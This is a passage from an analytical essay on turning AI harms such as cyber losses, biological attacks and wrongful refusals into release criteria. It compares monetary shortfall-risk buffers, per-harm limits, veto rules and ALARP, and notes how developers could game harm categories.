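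Stating a price also lets outsiders object to it. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began to count a child's death as twice as costly as an adult's. It withdrew this guidance in February 2026, and its notice (Federal Register, 2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi's comment that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. In the example, if a fifth of the victims of the biological attack were children and each child's death counted double, the total buffer at γ = 0.05 would rise from $15.4bn to $34.5bn.

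A regulator that stops putting a monetary value on a harm still has to weigh that harm against the cost of preventing it. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, saying its past valuations were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that the agency still estimates what its rules cost companies, though those estimates are uncertain too. They add that the agency had published ranges as well as single figures for decades.

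Newsday quoted Viscusi as calling the zero value for lives saved "unprecedented". According to ABC News (2026), the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Even if it does, outsiders can no longer check how much weight it gives them. An AI developer that left wrongful refusals out of the total because they are hard to price would also be valuing them at zero.

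### The value of a statistical life

The $14m price in the example is close to the $14.2m that the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for a 2012 base year is $9.1m. The department adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

In *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, a memo to economists at the US Department of Homeland Security, Houser and Sunstein (2024) explain that the value of a statistical life is meant to measure what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, or what they demand for accepting one, not the worth of any particular person. At $14.2m, a person would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk. If 100,000 people each faced that risk, one would die on average, and together they would pay $14.2m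 to prevent that death.

This is a reasonable way to value the expected deaths in the example. The biological attack causes an expected ten deaths a year. Spread over about 340 million Americans, that is an annual risk of 3 in 100 million per person, which each would pay about 42 cents to avoid. Together they would pay $142m, almost the same as the expected loss of $0.14bn.

Shortfall risk instead multiplies the $14m price by 10,000 and treats the resulting $140bn as the loss in a year when the attack has happened. What people pay to avoid small risks doesn't show whether they think 10,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 10,000 separate deaths. The loss function determines how much more the attack counts. At γ = 0.05, one death adds 0.0007 to severity, so 10,000 deaths in separate years would add about 7 in total. The attack adds about 1,096, more than 150 times as much.

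The official figure is also unsuitable when each person's risk is large. At that rate, a person would pay $1.42m to avoid a 1 in 10 chance of death, but few people have that much money. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would disrupt hospitals, food supplies and government, and a sum of individual payments for small risks leaves out most of that damage. The figure is therefore least reliable for the catastrophes that determine the buffer.

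### How the prices change the buffer

The next table changes one price at a time and keeps the probabilities and the other prices as they were.

| Prices used | Total buffer at γ = 0.01 | Total buffer at γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $0.85bn | $15.4bn |
| Death at $7m instead of $14m | $0.65bn | $1.2bn |
| Death at $28m | $2.1bn | $142bn |
| Wrongful refusal at $1m instead of $10,000 | $12.9bn | $38.8bn |

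Using the highest price for a death instead of the lowest makes the buffer about three times as large at γ = 0.01 and almost 120 times as large at γ = 0.05. With exponential shortfall risk, doubling a loss has the same effect as doubling γ and then doubling the resulting buffer. The biological attack requires a buffer of $70.9bn at γ = 0.1, so it requires $141.8bn at γ = 0.05 if a death costs twice as much. A regulator therefore can't choose γ sensibly until it has set the prices.

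Even small changes in the value of a statistical life can reverse the result of the test. A developer with $5bn would pass with the Department of Transportation's figure for 2019, $10.9m, and fail with the one for 2020, $11.6m. Part of that increase is inflation. Because γ is a number per $bn, a regulator should lower it as prices rise, or releases will become harder to approve even when the harms they risk are the same.

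Raising the price of a wrongful refusal to $1m makes fairness the most important harm, because refusals alone then require a buffer of $23.5bn, compared with $14.8bn for the biological attack. The two buffers are equal when a refusal is priced at about $750,000. A price of $10,000 might represent a few months of lost pay, whereas $1m would imply that the refusal is a grave wrong in itself. The earlier conclusion that fairness hardly affects the buffer therefore depended on the price, and the value of a statistical life does not help in choosing that price.

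### Options that nobody can rank

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in at least two ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends the term for values that no common unit can measure. Joseph Raz applied it to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good, and used "incomparable" as a synonym.

Chang argues that people can compare things without a common unit. They may be able to rank the things or say roughly how much better one is. For example, a regulator may be sure that 10,000 deaths are worse than 50,000 wrongful refusals without knowing how many times worse.

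Shortfall risk uses an expected value, which depends on how much outcomes differ as well as how they rank. Utility theory derives the sizes of these differences from choices between gambles, such as the regulator's choice between one cyber disaster for certain and a chance of two. The method requires completeness, meaning that for any two options, the decision-maker prefers one or is indifferent between them.

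Raz denies completeness. In his best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Chang calls this the small improvement argument.

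Suppose one release plan has stronger biological safeguards and another produces fairer hiring decisions, and a regulator judges neither to be better. The developer then cuts the expected cyber loss under the first plan by $1m. If the plans had been equally good, the first would now be better. If the regulator still judges neither to be better, no set of prices on the harms can represent its judgement, because any set would have ranked one plan above the other or valued them equally before the cut.

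Some philosophers reply that one career is better and the person does not know which. Others say that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In her view they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, even though neither seems more creative than the other. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, leads from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small improvement cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics dispute the premise about small improvements, and it is open to doubt because many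 small steps can add up to a large difference.

The disagreement affects what a regulator can claim about its decision. Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, holds that reasons alone can't fully explain what people want when their options are incommensurable. A regulator choosing between such options would have to admit that its reasons didn't fully explain its choice. Supporters of parity think a positive relation between the options leaves room for a rational decision. On either view, a single exact price would make the regulator's judgement look more precise than it is.

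The best reply is to use a range of prices and rank two options only if the ranking is the same throughout the range. This is close to Chang's suggestion that some values have only an imprecise unit. Suppose a regulator considers any price from $7m to $28m per death acceptable. A safeguard that prevents two expected deaths is then worth between $14m and $56m. The regulator can rank it above an equally expensive safeguard that prevents $10m of cyber losses, but can't rank it against one that prevents $40m.

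If the release test used the same range at γ = 0.05, a developer would clearly pass only with at least $142bn and clearly fail only with less than $1.2bn. Most developers would fall between these amounts, so the test would give no answer for them. The range would accurately reflect the regulator's uncertainty, but the regulator would need some other basis for deciding these cases.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a related technique, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It tests each option in many plausible futures and against several measures of success. They report that such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI. They also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms nobody can quantify.

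### Goods that people value in different ways

A regulator that can rank every option may still object to pricing a life. Chang includes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein among those who think that a gain in one value cannot always make up for a loss in another. Anderson gives some goods, such as human life, a status that ordinary commodities lack. If the same unit measured the value of a child and of a beach holiday, parents' attitudes to the two should differ only in degree, but they also differ in kind.

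A modest version of this objection is compatible with all the assumptions of utility theory. Chang notes that one option can be better overall even though choosing it means losing something that nothing else can replace. A regulator could therefore rank every release plan and still think that the developer owes the victims more than money. Using utility numbers to represent that ranking does not imply that money and lives are the same kind of good.

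A stronger reading is that no amount of money can outweigh a life, which Chang calls trumping. Trumping violates continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is no loss, B is the loss of one dollar and C is a death, no such gamble exists for someone who gives life absolute priority, because they would rather lose the dollar than accept any chance of the death, however small.

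Few people live by this rule, since they accept small risks of death when they drive to save time or money. The rule would forbid an AI developer from releasing any model that might cause a death. Chang also describes a weaker version in which only a large enough amount of one value outweighs any amount of the other. For example, human extinction might outweigh any financial loss, while a single death would not.

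This version is more plausible but difficult to apply to very small probabilities. If extinction outweighed every financial loss at any probability, a developer would have to give up everything it owned to reduce the chance of extinction from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss would capture most of the same concern and preserve continuity. But a regulator would then have to choose the size of that loss, which at γ = 0.05 would determine almost the whole buffer.

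Raz offers another reason for refusing to set a price, which is that being unwilling to exchange a friend for money is part of what friendship is. Chang argues against this in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*. One possible reply is that people refuse because friendship matters far more to them than money, which is itself a comparison. Similarly, an official who is offended at being asked the price of a life may still have a very clear ranking of lives and money.

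A 2024 government memo signed by Sunstein and the economist David Houser suggests a practical compromise. It recommended valuing a statistical life at $13.2m, but said that quantified costs and benefits should not be the only basis for calling a regulation justified. It listed equity, human dignity and fairness among the values that analysts may be unable to quantify. Chang finds a similar idea in Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value but hinted that a common currency might do for "practical purposes".

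For AI releases, this would mean requiring a large enough buffer but not treating it as sufficient to justify a release. The proposed criterion is compatible with that, because under it a developer may release a model *only* if the buffer is large enough. The danger is that a developer with a passing score would present the decision as settled.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose one model wrongly refuses 10,000 job applicants at random, and another wrongly refuses 10,000 applicants who all belong to the same ethnic group. At $10,000 per refusal, each model costs $100m. Many people would consider the second model worse, because it treats members of that group as less deserving of a job. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) defines a fairness assessment as a measure of how likely a model is to treat one group less favourably when the groups do not differ in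 a relevant way.

Concern about differences between groups can violate utility independence. Suppose a regulator measures severity as the number of people refused plus half the difference between the numbers of men and women refused. It compares a certainty of 10,000 refusals among men with a 55% chance of none and a 45% chance of 20,000.

| Women refused | Severity with 10,000 men refused for certain | Expected severity of the gamble |
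|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 13,500 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |

The regulator prefers the gamble if no women lose out and the certain outcome if 10,000 do. Its preference between gambles about men therefore depends on what happens to women. With one attribute for each sex, no value of the interaction constant k can represent this dependence.

The regulator can solve this problem by choosing better attributes. If it uses the total number of refusals and the gap between groups, severity in this example is a weighted sum of the two. But the regulator then has to put a monetary value on the gap and decide how to measure it. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 fairness metrics and warn that choosing one makes an assessor less sensitive to problems that the others would detect.

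Chang traces a deeper objection to John Rawls, who argued that a benefit to one person cannot compensate for another person's hardship. Measuring the gap does not answer this objection. Adding losses into one total allows such compensation, because lower cyber losses for companies can offset more wrongful refusals. Paying the rejected applicants would help, but a sufficient buffer does not guarantee those payments. The objection is about fairness between people, so changing the shape of the utility function cannot fully answer it. It supports setting a separate limit on discrimination.

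### Scores for waste sites and drugs

In 1986 the US Department of Energy used multi-attribute utility to compare five possible sites for burying nuclear waste. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) described the work in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*. The analysis combined health effects, environmental and social damage, and cost. Yucca Mountain in Nevada ranked first, followed by Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah and Hanford in Washington state.

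The department had to recommend three sites for detailed study. It chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, which had ranked first, third and last, because it wanted sites in different types of rock. This concern was legitimate. Richton Dome and Deaf Smith County are both in salt and might have failed for the same reason, and a ranking of single sites does not show which three make the best combination. In 1987 Congress ended the comparison by directing the department to study only Yucca Mountain.

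The department chose the site ranked last, but the score made this visible, so the department had to explain its choice. A published shortfall-risk calculation could likewise make a developer or regulator explain a decision about an AI release that went against it.

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes how a group of experts gave each of 20 drugs a single harm score. They scored the drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime. The experts then weighted the criteria and added the results, which is the additive form of utility (k = 0). On a scale from 0 to 100, alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack cocaine 54.

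In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) rejected the idea that governments could use a ranking of harmfulness to decide how strictly to control each drug. One difficulty is that a drug's harm depends on how many people use it and on the law. Alcohol is legal and widely used, so its high score does not show that it would cause more harm than heroin if both were equally available.

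A score for an AI model has the same weakness unless it applies to a particular release plan, as the proposed criterion does.

### Two recent scores for AI

Piorkowski and colleagues expect strong demand for one overall AI risk score, as there is for school grades and energy ratings. They warn that a summary can hide critical information and that people tend to drop its caveats as they pass the score on. A regulator and a company need different summaries of the same model.

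*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes a public dashboard that lets users make some of these choices. It covers 18 models and groups 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks by the four risks that the EU Code always requires developers to assess. A higher score means safer behaviour. The dashboard has no category for fairness.

Users can combine the safety score s with a measure of the model's capability c, which also has a scale from 0 to 100. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

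score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight w. At w = 0, only safe behaviour matters, and at w = 1, only lack of capability does. Suppose one model is well behaved and capable, with s = 90 and c = 80, and another is badly behaved and weak, with s = 40 and c = 20. The first scores better if w is below about 0.37, and the second scores better if w is higher. The user therefore has to judge whether behaviour or capability is more dangerous, because the tests can't determine this.

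The published overall scores match a plain average of the four risk scores, not the geometric mean, so one point on manipulation offsets one point on biological and other weapons. This is an exchange rate between risks, even though it involves no money. The choice of average changes the order of two developers whose overall scores are close.

| Developer | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Plain average | Geometric mean |
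|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 58.4 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 58.9 |

The geometric mean penalises xAI's low score for manipulation more heavily, so Z.ai moves ahead. Neither average reflects how much damage each risk could cause.

The dashboard also lets users switch from average to worst-case results, which count only a model's lowest score on each item across several versions of the request. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, at 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. Across the 18 models, switching to the worst case lowers scores by 15 to 37 points. This helps users find models that behave well only when a request has familiar wording, but it does not measure how often bad behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

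In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but it supports the worry about caveats. A monetary score could be even easier to misread, since a "$15.4bn buffer" sounds like enough money to pay for the damage.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, try to set priorities without putting a price on harm. They use 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that rates the severity of ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The ratings rank severity, but the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

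For each kind of harm, Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each of the five positive severity levels, separately for the three types of rating. They then apply two versions of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. Here the index is high when most incidents fall into the same few levels. Environmental harm has the highest value on both versions and malicious content the lowest.

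The index does not depend on which level the incidents fall into, so it would give the same result whether every incident had the lowest rating or the highest. The first version of the index would be about 0.462 if all incidents were at one level, and environmental harm scores 0.461. Almost all environmental harm incidents are at one level, and Giudici and colleagues' separate severity measure indicates that this level is low.

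On that separate measure, malicious content scores highest for direct harm and environmental harm scores lowest. The second version of the Gini index ranks all ten harms in the opposite order. Giudici and colleagues state that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, prevalence or importance, but they suggest that the harms at the top may deserve closer examination. A developer that prioritized harms by this index alone would start with those rated lowest for direct harm.

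Their measure of severity is more useful for setting priorities, and it correctly treats the ratings as only an order. But it can't replace prices in the release criterion. Calculating shortfall risk means weighing a small chance of a level 5 harm against a large chance of a level 2 harm, which requires knowing how much worse level 5 is.

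## Rules that keep the harms separate

A regulator that doesn't want to combine all harms into one monetary loss can require a separate buffer for each. The acceptance condition then applies to a list of buffers instead of a single amount. Financial mathematicians have worked out how to set such a condition, when it reduces to a single number, and how much each harm contributes.

### A buffer for each harm

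Armenti and colleagues write X for the list of losses and m for the list of buffers. The buffers are acceptable if

E[ℓ(X − m)] ≤ 0

Each buffer is subtracted from its own loss, and the loss function ℓ then combines the uncovered losses into one severity. The acceptance level is zero because ℓ is negative when the buffers are more than sufficient. The multivariate shortfall risk is the lowest total of any acceptable list of buffers. *Dual representations for systemic risk measures* contrasts this with adding money after the losses have been combined, which measures the cost of a bailout. A release criterion needs the first approach because its buffers must be in place before losses occur.

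The choice of ℓ determines whether the relationship between harms affects the buffers. In the three-harm example at γ = 0.05, ℓ could be the exponential severity of the total uncovered loss, the sum of the three separate severities, or the sum of these two functions. If the harms are independent, all three choices give a total of $15.4bn. The next table shows the results if the biological attack occurs only in years with the $5bn cyber loss.

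| Loss function | Cyber loss | Biological attack | Wrongful refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the total | Any division | Any division | Any division | $17.9bn |
| Sum of separate severities | $0.47bn | $14.8bn | $0.10bn | $15.4bn |
| Both added together | $0.89bn | $15.2bn | $0.53bn | $16.6bn |

The first function responds to the dependence but doesn't determine how the money is divided. Armenti and colleagues point out that a regulator using it could ask one bank for €110m and another for €500m, or equally ask the first for €610m and the second for nothing. Banks would hardly accept that. An AI developer that holds all the money itself might not mind, but the victims would if the money were earmarked for particular harms.

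The second function ignores the dependence, as before, but it gives each harm a definite buffer.

The third function gives definite buffers and responds to the dependence, but it adds the same $0.42bn to every harm's buffer, even the one for wrongful refusals, which have no connection with the attack. The exponential form causes this equal split. In Armenti and colleagues' exponential example, with two normally distributed losses, the part that depends on their correlation is also split equally, however much the losses differ in size. In their example with a quadratic function and three losses, two highly correlated losses are each allocated more of the extra money than an independent third. A regulator that wants the buffers to show which harms make each other worse should therefore avoid the exponential version.

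### Buffers in different units

These buffers are all measured in money. *Set-valued shortfall and divergence risk measures* (Ararat, Hamel and Rudloff, 2017) instead expresses each asset in its own physical units and gives it its own loss function. It defines shortfall risk as the set of all buffer lists that make the position acceptable.

For AI, the buffer against deaths could be the number of lives that stockpiled treatments could save. The buffer against wrongful refusals could be the number that human reviewers could reverse in time. The regulator would choose how fast severity rises with each death and each wrongful refusal, but would not need to put a price on either.

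Deciding when a list of expected severities is low enough would also require a rule. The strictest rule in Ararat and colleagues' paper requires every harm to meet its own limit, so extra cash cannot make up for missing treatments. If severity rises as fast as it did in the priced example, the developer needs at least $0.47bn for cyber losses, the capacity to save 1,057 lives and the capacity to reverse about 10,100 refusals.

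Another rule limits a weighted sum of the expected severities, which allows some compensation between harms. With equal weights on cyber losses and deaths, and no other harms, a developer with unlimited cash for cyber losses would need the capacity to save only 67 lives. The weights act as an exchange rate between severities rather than between dollars and deaths. A third rule imposes several weighted limits at once, so a regulator could allow limited compensation.

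Under the strictest rule, the regulator often cannot rank two release plans. If one plan needs more cash and the other more treatments, neither plan's set of acceptable buffers contains the other's. The regulator can still pass or fail each plan by checking whether the developer's actual buffers are in that plan's set.

The developer has to choose one list from the set. *On the Separability of Vector-Valued Risk Measures* (2024) notes that this choice often requires another rule, such as picking the list with the lowest total capital. Such a rule brings back prices, but they are prices of protection, so a developer can find out what a stockpile costs without deciding what a life is worth. *Dual representations for systemic risk measures* shows that the lowest cost at every possible combination of prices is enough to reconstruct the whole set, so a regulator that publishes the set does not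 favour any particular prices.

Ararat and colleagues introduce exchange rates later, when they let the investor trade one asset for another in a market with transaction costs. An AI developer could similarly spend cash on treatments before a release, but there may be none left to buy after an attack.

### When one number is enough

The lists so far fix each buffer in advance. A developer could instead fix only the total and divide it after learning which harm has occurred. Doldi, Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2023) proved in *Are Shortfall Systemic Risk Measures One Dimensional?* that, under mild conditions, this arrangement reduces to ordinary shortfall risk for a single total.

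Suppose the total buffer is m and the holder can move money freely between accounts after the outcome. The holder can then divide the total position plus m among the accounts in any way, and chooses the division with the highest utility. That utility depends only on the sum being divided, so it can be written as a function g of the sum. The acceptance condition becomes E[g(total position + m)] ≥ 0, which has the same form as the condition for one kind of loss.

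In the three-harm example, with a separate exponential severity for each harm, the best division leaves all three accounts with the same uncovered loss. The function g is then exponential too, but with a third of the original γ. The required buffer falls from $15.4bn to $1.1bn.

This large saving depends on "freely" allowing very large transfers between accounts. In a typical year with a biological attack, the total uncovered loss would be about $139bn. If the three accounts shared it equally, those for cyber losses and wrongful refusals would each have to give up about $46bn to help pay for the attack. Banks that guarantee one another's debts could make transfers like this, but victims of fraud and rejected job applicants cannot.

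Kaakaï, Matoussi and Tamtalini (2022), in *Estimation of Systemic Shortfall Risk Measure using Stochastic Algorithms*, raise a similar objection to adding up the profits and losses of different banks. A portfolio manager can offset losses with profits, but no bank will willingly pay for another's losses.

A common pool that pays victims of any harm but never takes money from them is more realistic.

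| Arrangement at γ = 0.05 | Required money |
|---|---|
| Separate buffers, fixed in advance | $15.4bn |
| Common pool that can only pay out | $13.1bn |
| Free transfers between all accounts | $1.1bn |

The size of the common pool is a single number, but the regulator can no longer calculate it from the distribution of the total loss. A loss of $140bn from one harm is more severe than the same loss spread over three, and the pool can pay for losses but can't move them from one harm to another. The distribution of the total loss would be enough if the regulator cared only about the total uncovered loss.

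Doldi and colleagues also cover transfers possible only within groups, which leaves one number per group. Money can reasonably move between cyber losses and lost wages, since both are financial, but not between these and deaths. If money moves freely within the financial group, that group needs $0.55bn and the biological attack still needs $14.8bn, so almost all of the saving disappears.

### Four simpler rules

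Many risk assessments combine harms without a buffer. In the comparison below, all thresholds are invented.

A *weighted sum* adds the risks and compares the result with one limit. Here the weights are the prices from the example, and the expected total loss must not exceed $0.7bn. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the actions of AI agents, uses a weighted sum over different kinds of risk and different contexts. Its optional coefficient shows whether a few entries dominate the score, which is a useful warning, but the result depends on what the entries measure. In the three-harm example, cyber losses make up 65% of the expected total, so a coefficient based on expected losses would flag those rather than the biological attack.

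The *highest single level* rule rates each harm separately and gives the model the worst rating. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, provide ratings that would suit this rule. They place each scenario in a likelihood band and in one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They favour the highest reasonable estimate when assessors disagree. Each severity level covers deaths, economic damage and environmental damage, which implies a rough exchange rate between them. In the comparison, a harm counts as high if its expected loss is above $0.5bn, and the model fails if any harm is high.

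*Veto limits* cap each harm separately, in its own terms. Here the annual probability must be at most 10% for the $5bn cyber loss, 0.1% for the biological attack and 25% for the 50,000 refusals.

The last rule is *globally at least equivalent*. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as an established practice in which a risk may be acceptable if equal or greater reductions have been achieved elsewhere. In the comparison, the new model replaces one with an expected loss of $0.9bn, so its own total expected loss must not exceed that amount.

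The four release plans differ only in the probabilities of the bad outcomes.

| Release plan | $5bn cyber loss | Biological attack | 50,000 refusals | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on biology | 1% | 0.2% | 20% | $0.63bn |
| Weak on cyber | 8% | 0.01% | 10% | $0.65bn |
| Mediocre on everything | 6% | 0.1% | 25% | $0.75bn |
| At every veto limit | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | $0.95bn |

Every rule accepts at least one plan that another rejects.

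| Release plan | Weighted sum | Highest level | Veto limits | At least equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on biology | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Weak on cyber | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Mediocre on everything | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| At every veto limit | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The plan that is weak on biology shows the main danger of compensation, because it doubles the original probability of a biological attack and makes up for this with fewer cyber losses. Under the equivalence rule, a developer replacing the model in the original example could double the probability of an attack if it also cut the probability of the $5bn cyber loss from 5% to 2%. The people protected from cyber losses would not be the people exposed to the attack. The equivalence rule also treats the old model's risk as acceptable, so a new model is easier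 to approve if the old one was dangerous.

Veto limits prevent this exchange but do not address the total. If they limit only the probability of an event, they also do not account for its severity. Suppose an attack were half as likely as in the original release but would kill twice as many people, 20,000. The release would pass the biological veto limit, although shortfall risk at γ = 0.05 would require $128bn for that harm alone.

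Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The case for such a veto is strong when the risk is a mass-casualty attack, because cheaper fraud prevention can't compensate the people killed. The case is weaker for ordinary financial losses, where money can compensate the victims and a fixed limit could block a model that is much safer in other respects.

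### A hybrid rule

A regulator could therefore combine the two approaches, with veto limits for catastrophes and shortfall risk for everything else. This combination is a proposal and does not come from the finance literature. A developer may release the model only if both conditions hold:

- for every catastrophic harm H, P(H ≥ c) ≤ p, where the regulator sets the size c and the probability p for each harm;
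- E[ℓ(R − B)] ≤ x0, where R is the total of all remaining losses in money and B is the money available to pay for them.

The third comparison rule in Ararat and colleagues' paper has a similar structure, but it limits expected severities and requires convex loss functions. A limit on a probability is a value-at-risk condition. *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024) studies sets of acceptable buffers based on value at risk.

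Suppose the regulator defines a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths in a year and sets p at 0.1%. The original example just meets this limit. The remaining harms, cyber losses and wrongful refusals, need a buffer of $0.57bn at γ = 0.05 instead of the $15.4bn for all three harms.

The hybrid also makes γ easier to choose. If the regulator wants to give large cyber losses much more weight, it can raise γ to 0.5 and still require a buffer of only $1.1bn. Using the same γ for all three harms would require a buffer of $127bn, nearly all of it for the biological attack.

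Years with fewer than 50 deaths stay in R, so the regulator still has to put a monetary value on those deaths. The value of a statistical life is easier to defend for so few deaths than for 10,000 at once. Because these deaths are in R, the rule also adds them to any financial damage, whereas California's definition of a catastrophe does not combine the two.

The rule has two drawbacks. A developer that meets the veto limit does not have to set aside money for the victims of a biological attack, so the regulator would need a separate insurance requirement. A single limit at 50 deaths also does not account for how far a catastrophe exceeds it, so the regulator could add stricter limits for larger ones, such as 0.01% for 1,000 deaths. The model in the original example would then fail until its safeguards made the attack ten times less likely.

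### Jumps at the limit

Under a veto, the developer in the example needs $0.57bn if the probability of the attack is 0.099%, but no amount of money is enough if it is 0.101%. The same change would raise shortfall risk for all three harms only from $15.3bn to $15.5bn. Both criteria end in a pass or a fail, but a developer that narrowly fails the shortfall risk criterion can add $0.2bn, while one that narrowly fails a veto must make the attack less likely.

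That is the purpose of a veto, and it would be reasonable if anyone could measure the probability precisely. But expert estimates of biological risk can easily differ by a factor of ten, and a developer whose first estimate is 0.101% has a strong incentive to look for an assumption that lowers it to 0.099%.

An intermediate zone would reduce this problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard approach called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which divides risks into those that are intolerable, those that developers should reduce where practicable, and those low enough to accept. For a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, for example, the regulator could require every further safeguard available at reasonable cost. A developer just below the limit would then face nearly the same demands as one just above it, apart from the ban. It would also have a reason to keep reducing the risk after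 passing.

### Many harms just below their limits

Suppose the regulator lists ten kinds of catastrophe and allows each an annual probability of up to 0.1%. If the catastrophes are independent and all are at the limit, the chance of at least one is about 1% a year and 9.5% over ten years, which is more than most people who agreed to the 0.1% limit would expect.

The regulator can add a limit, such as 0.2%, on the sum of the ten probabilities. By the union bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe then cannot exceed that limit, however the catastrophes depend on one another. This rule does not require putting prices on the harms, but it counts all catastrophes as equally bad.

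A limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe would be less suitable. If a single cause triggered all ten, that chance would be only 0.1%, and the release would pass. The ten probabilities would still add up to 1%, so the release would fail a limit on their sum.

The developer could find such causes with a Bayesian network, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes as a graph of events linked by conditional probabilities. One node might be the failure of a safeguard, linked to each catastrophe it could allow. The network would show which repair lowers several of the ten probabilities at once.

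### Redrawing the categories

A developer may be able to pass by changing the list of harms. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 0.15%, which is above the 0.1% limit for a single harm. If the developer lists attacks with viruses at 0.08% and attacks with bacteria at 0.07%, each is below that limit, and together they are below the 0.2% limit on the sum.

The regulator can prevent this if it defines catastrophes by their outcome. When the limit applies to 50 or more deaths from any cause, dividing the causes has no effect on whether an event counts. The count should also cover the whole year, because otherwise the developer could describe three related attacks with 30 deaths each as separate incidents.

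Separate buffers are even easier to manipulate. Suppose the developer splits the 10,000 potential victims of one attack into two regions of 5,000 and treats each region as a separate harm. If the loss function adds up separate severities, the required buffer at γ = 0.05 falls from $14.8bn to $1.3bn, although the attack is the same. Shortfall risk applied to the total loss would still require $14.8bn, which is a good reason to use the total for the monetary part of the hybrid.

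Wisakanto and colleagues' framework lets assessors sort the same scenarios by more than one set of categories. A regulator could therefore check a release by applying the limits under several sets of categories that it chose itself. A release that passed only under the developer's categories would need closer review.

Even if the categories are fixed, the developer could still split the release. Instead of one model with a 0.15% chance of causing a catastrophe, it could offer two specialised versions with a 0.075% chance each. Both would pass, and the public would face almost the same risk as before. To prevent this, the limits would have to apply to all of the developer's models together.
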